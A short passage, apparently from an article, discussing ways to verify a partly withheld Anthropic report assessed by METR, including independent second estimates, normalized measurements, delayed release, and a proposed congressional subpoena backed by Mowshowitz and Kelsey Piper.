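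Readers would need to trust one team less if a second reviewer examined the same evidence and reached its own estimate before seeing METR's. The difference between the two estimates would show roughly how much they depend on judgment. Anthropic could also publish some measurements relative to a starting value of 1, so that readers could check a claimed doubling without learning the original values. Or it could release the evidence once it no longer helps competitors. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers access to the full report even if the company objected.
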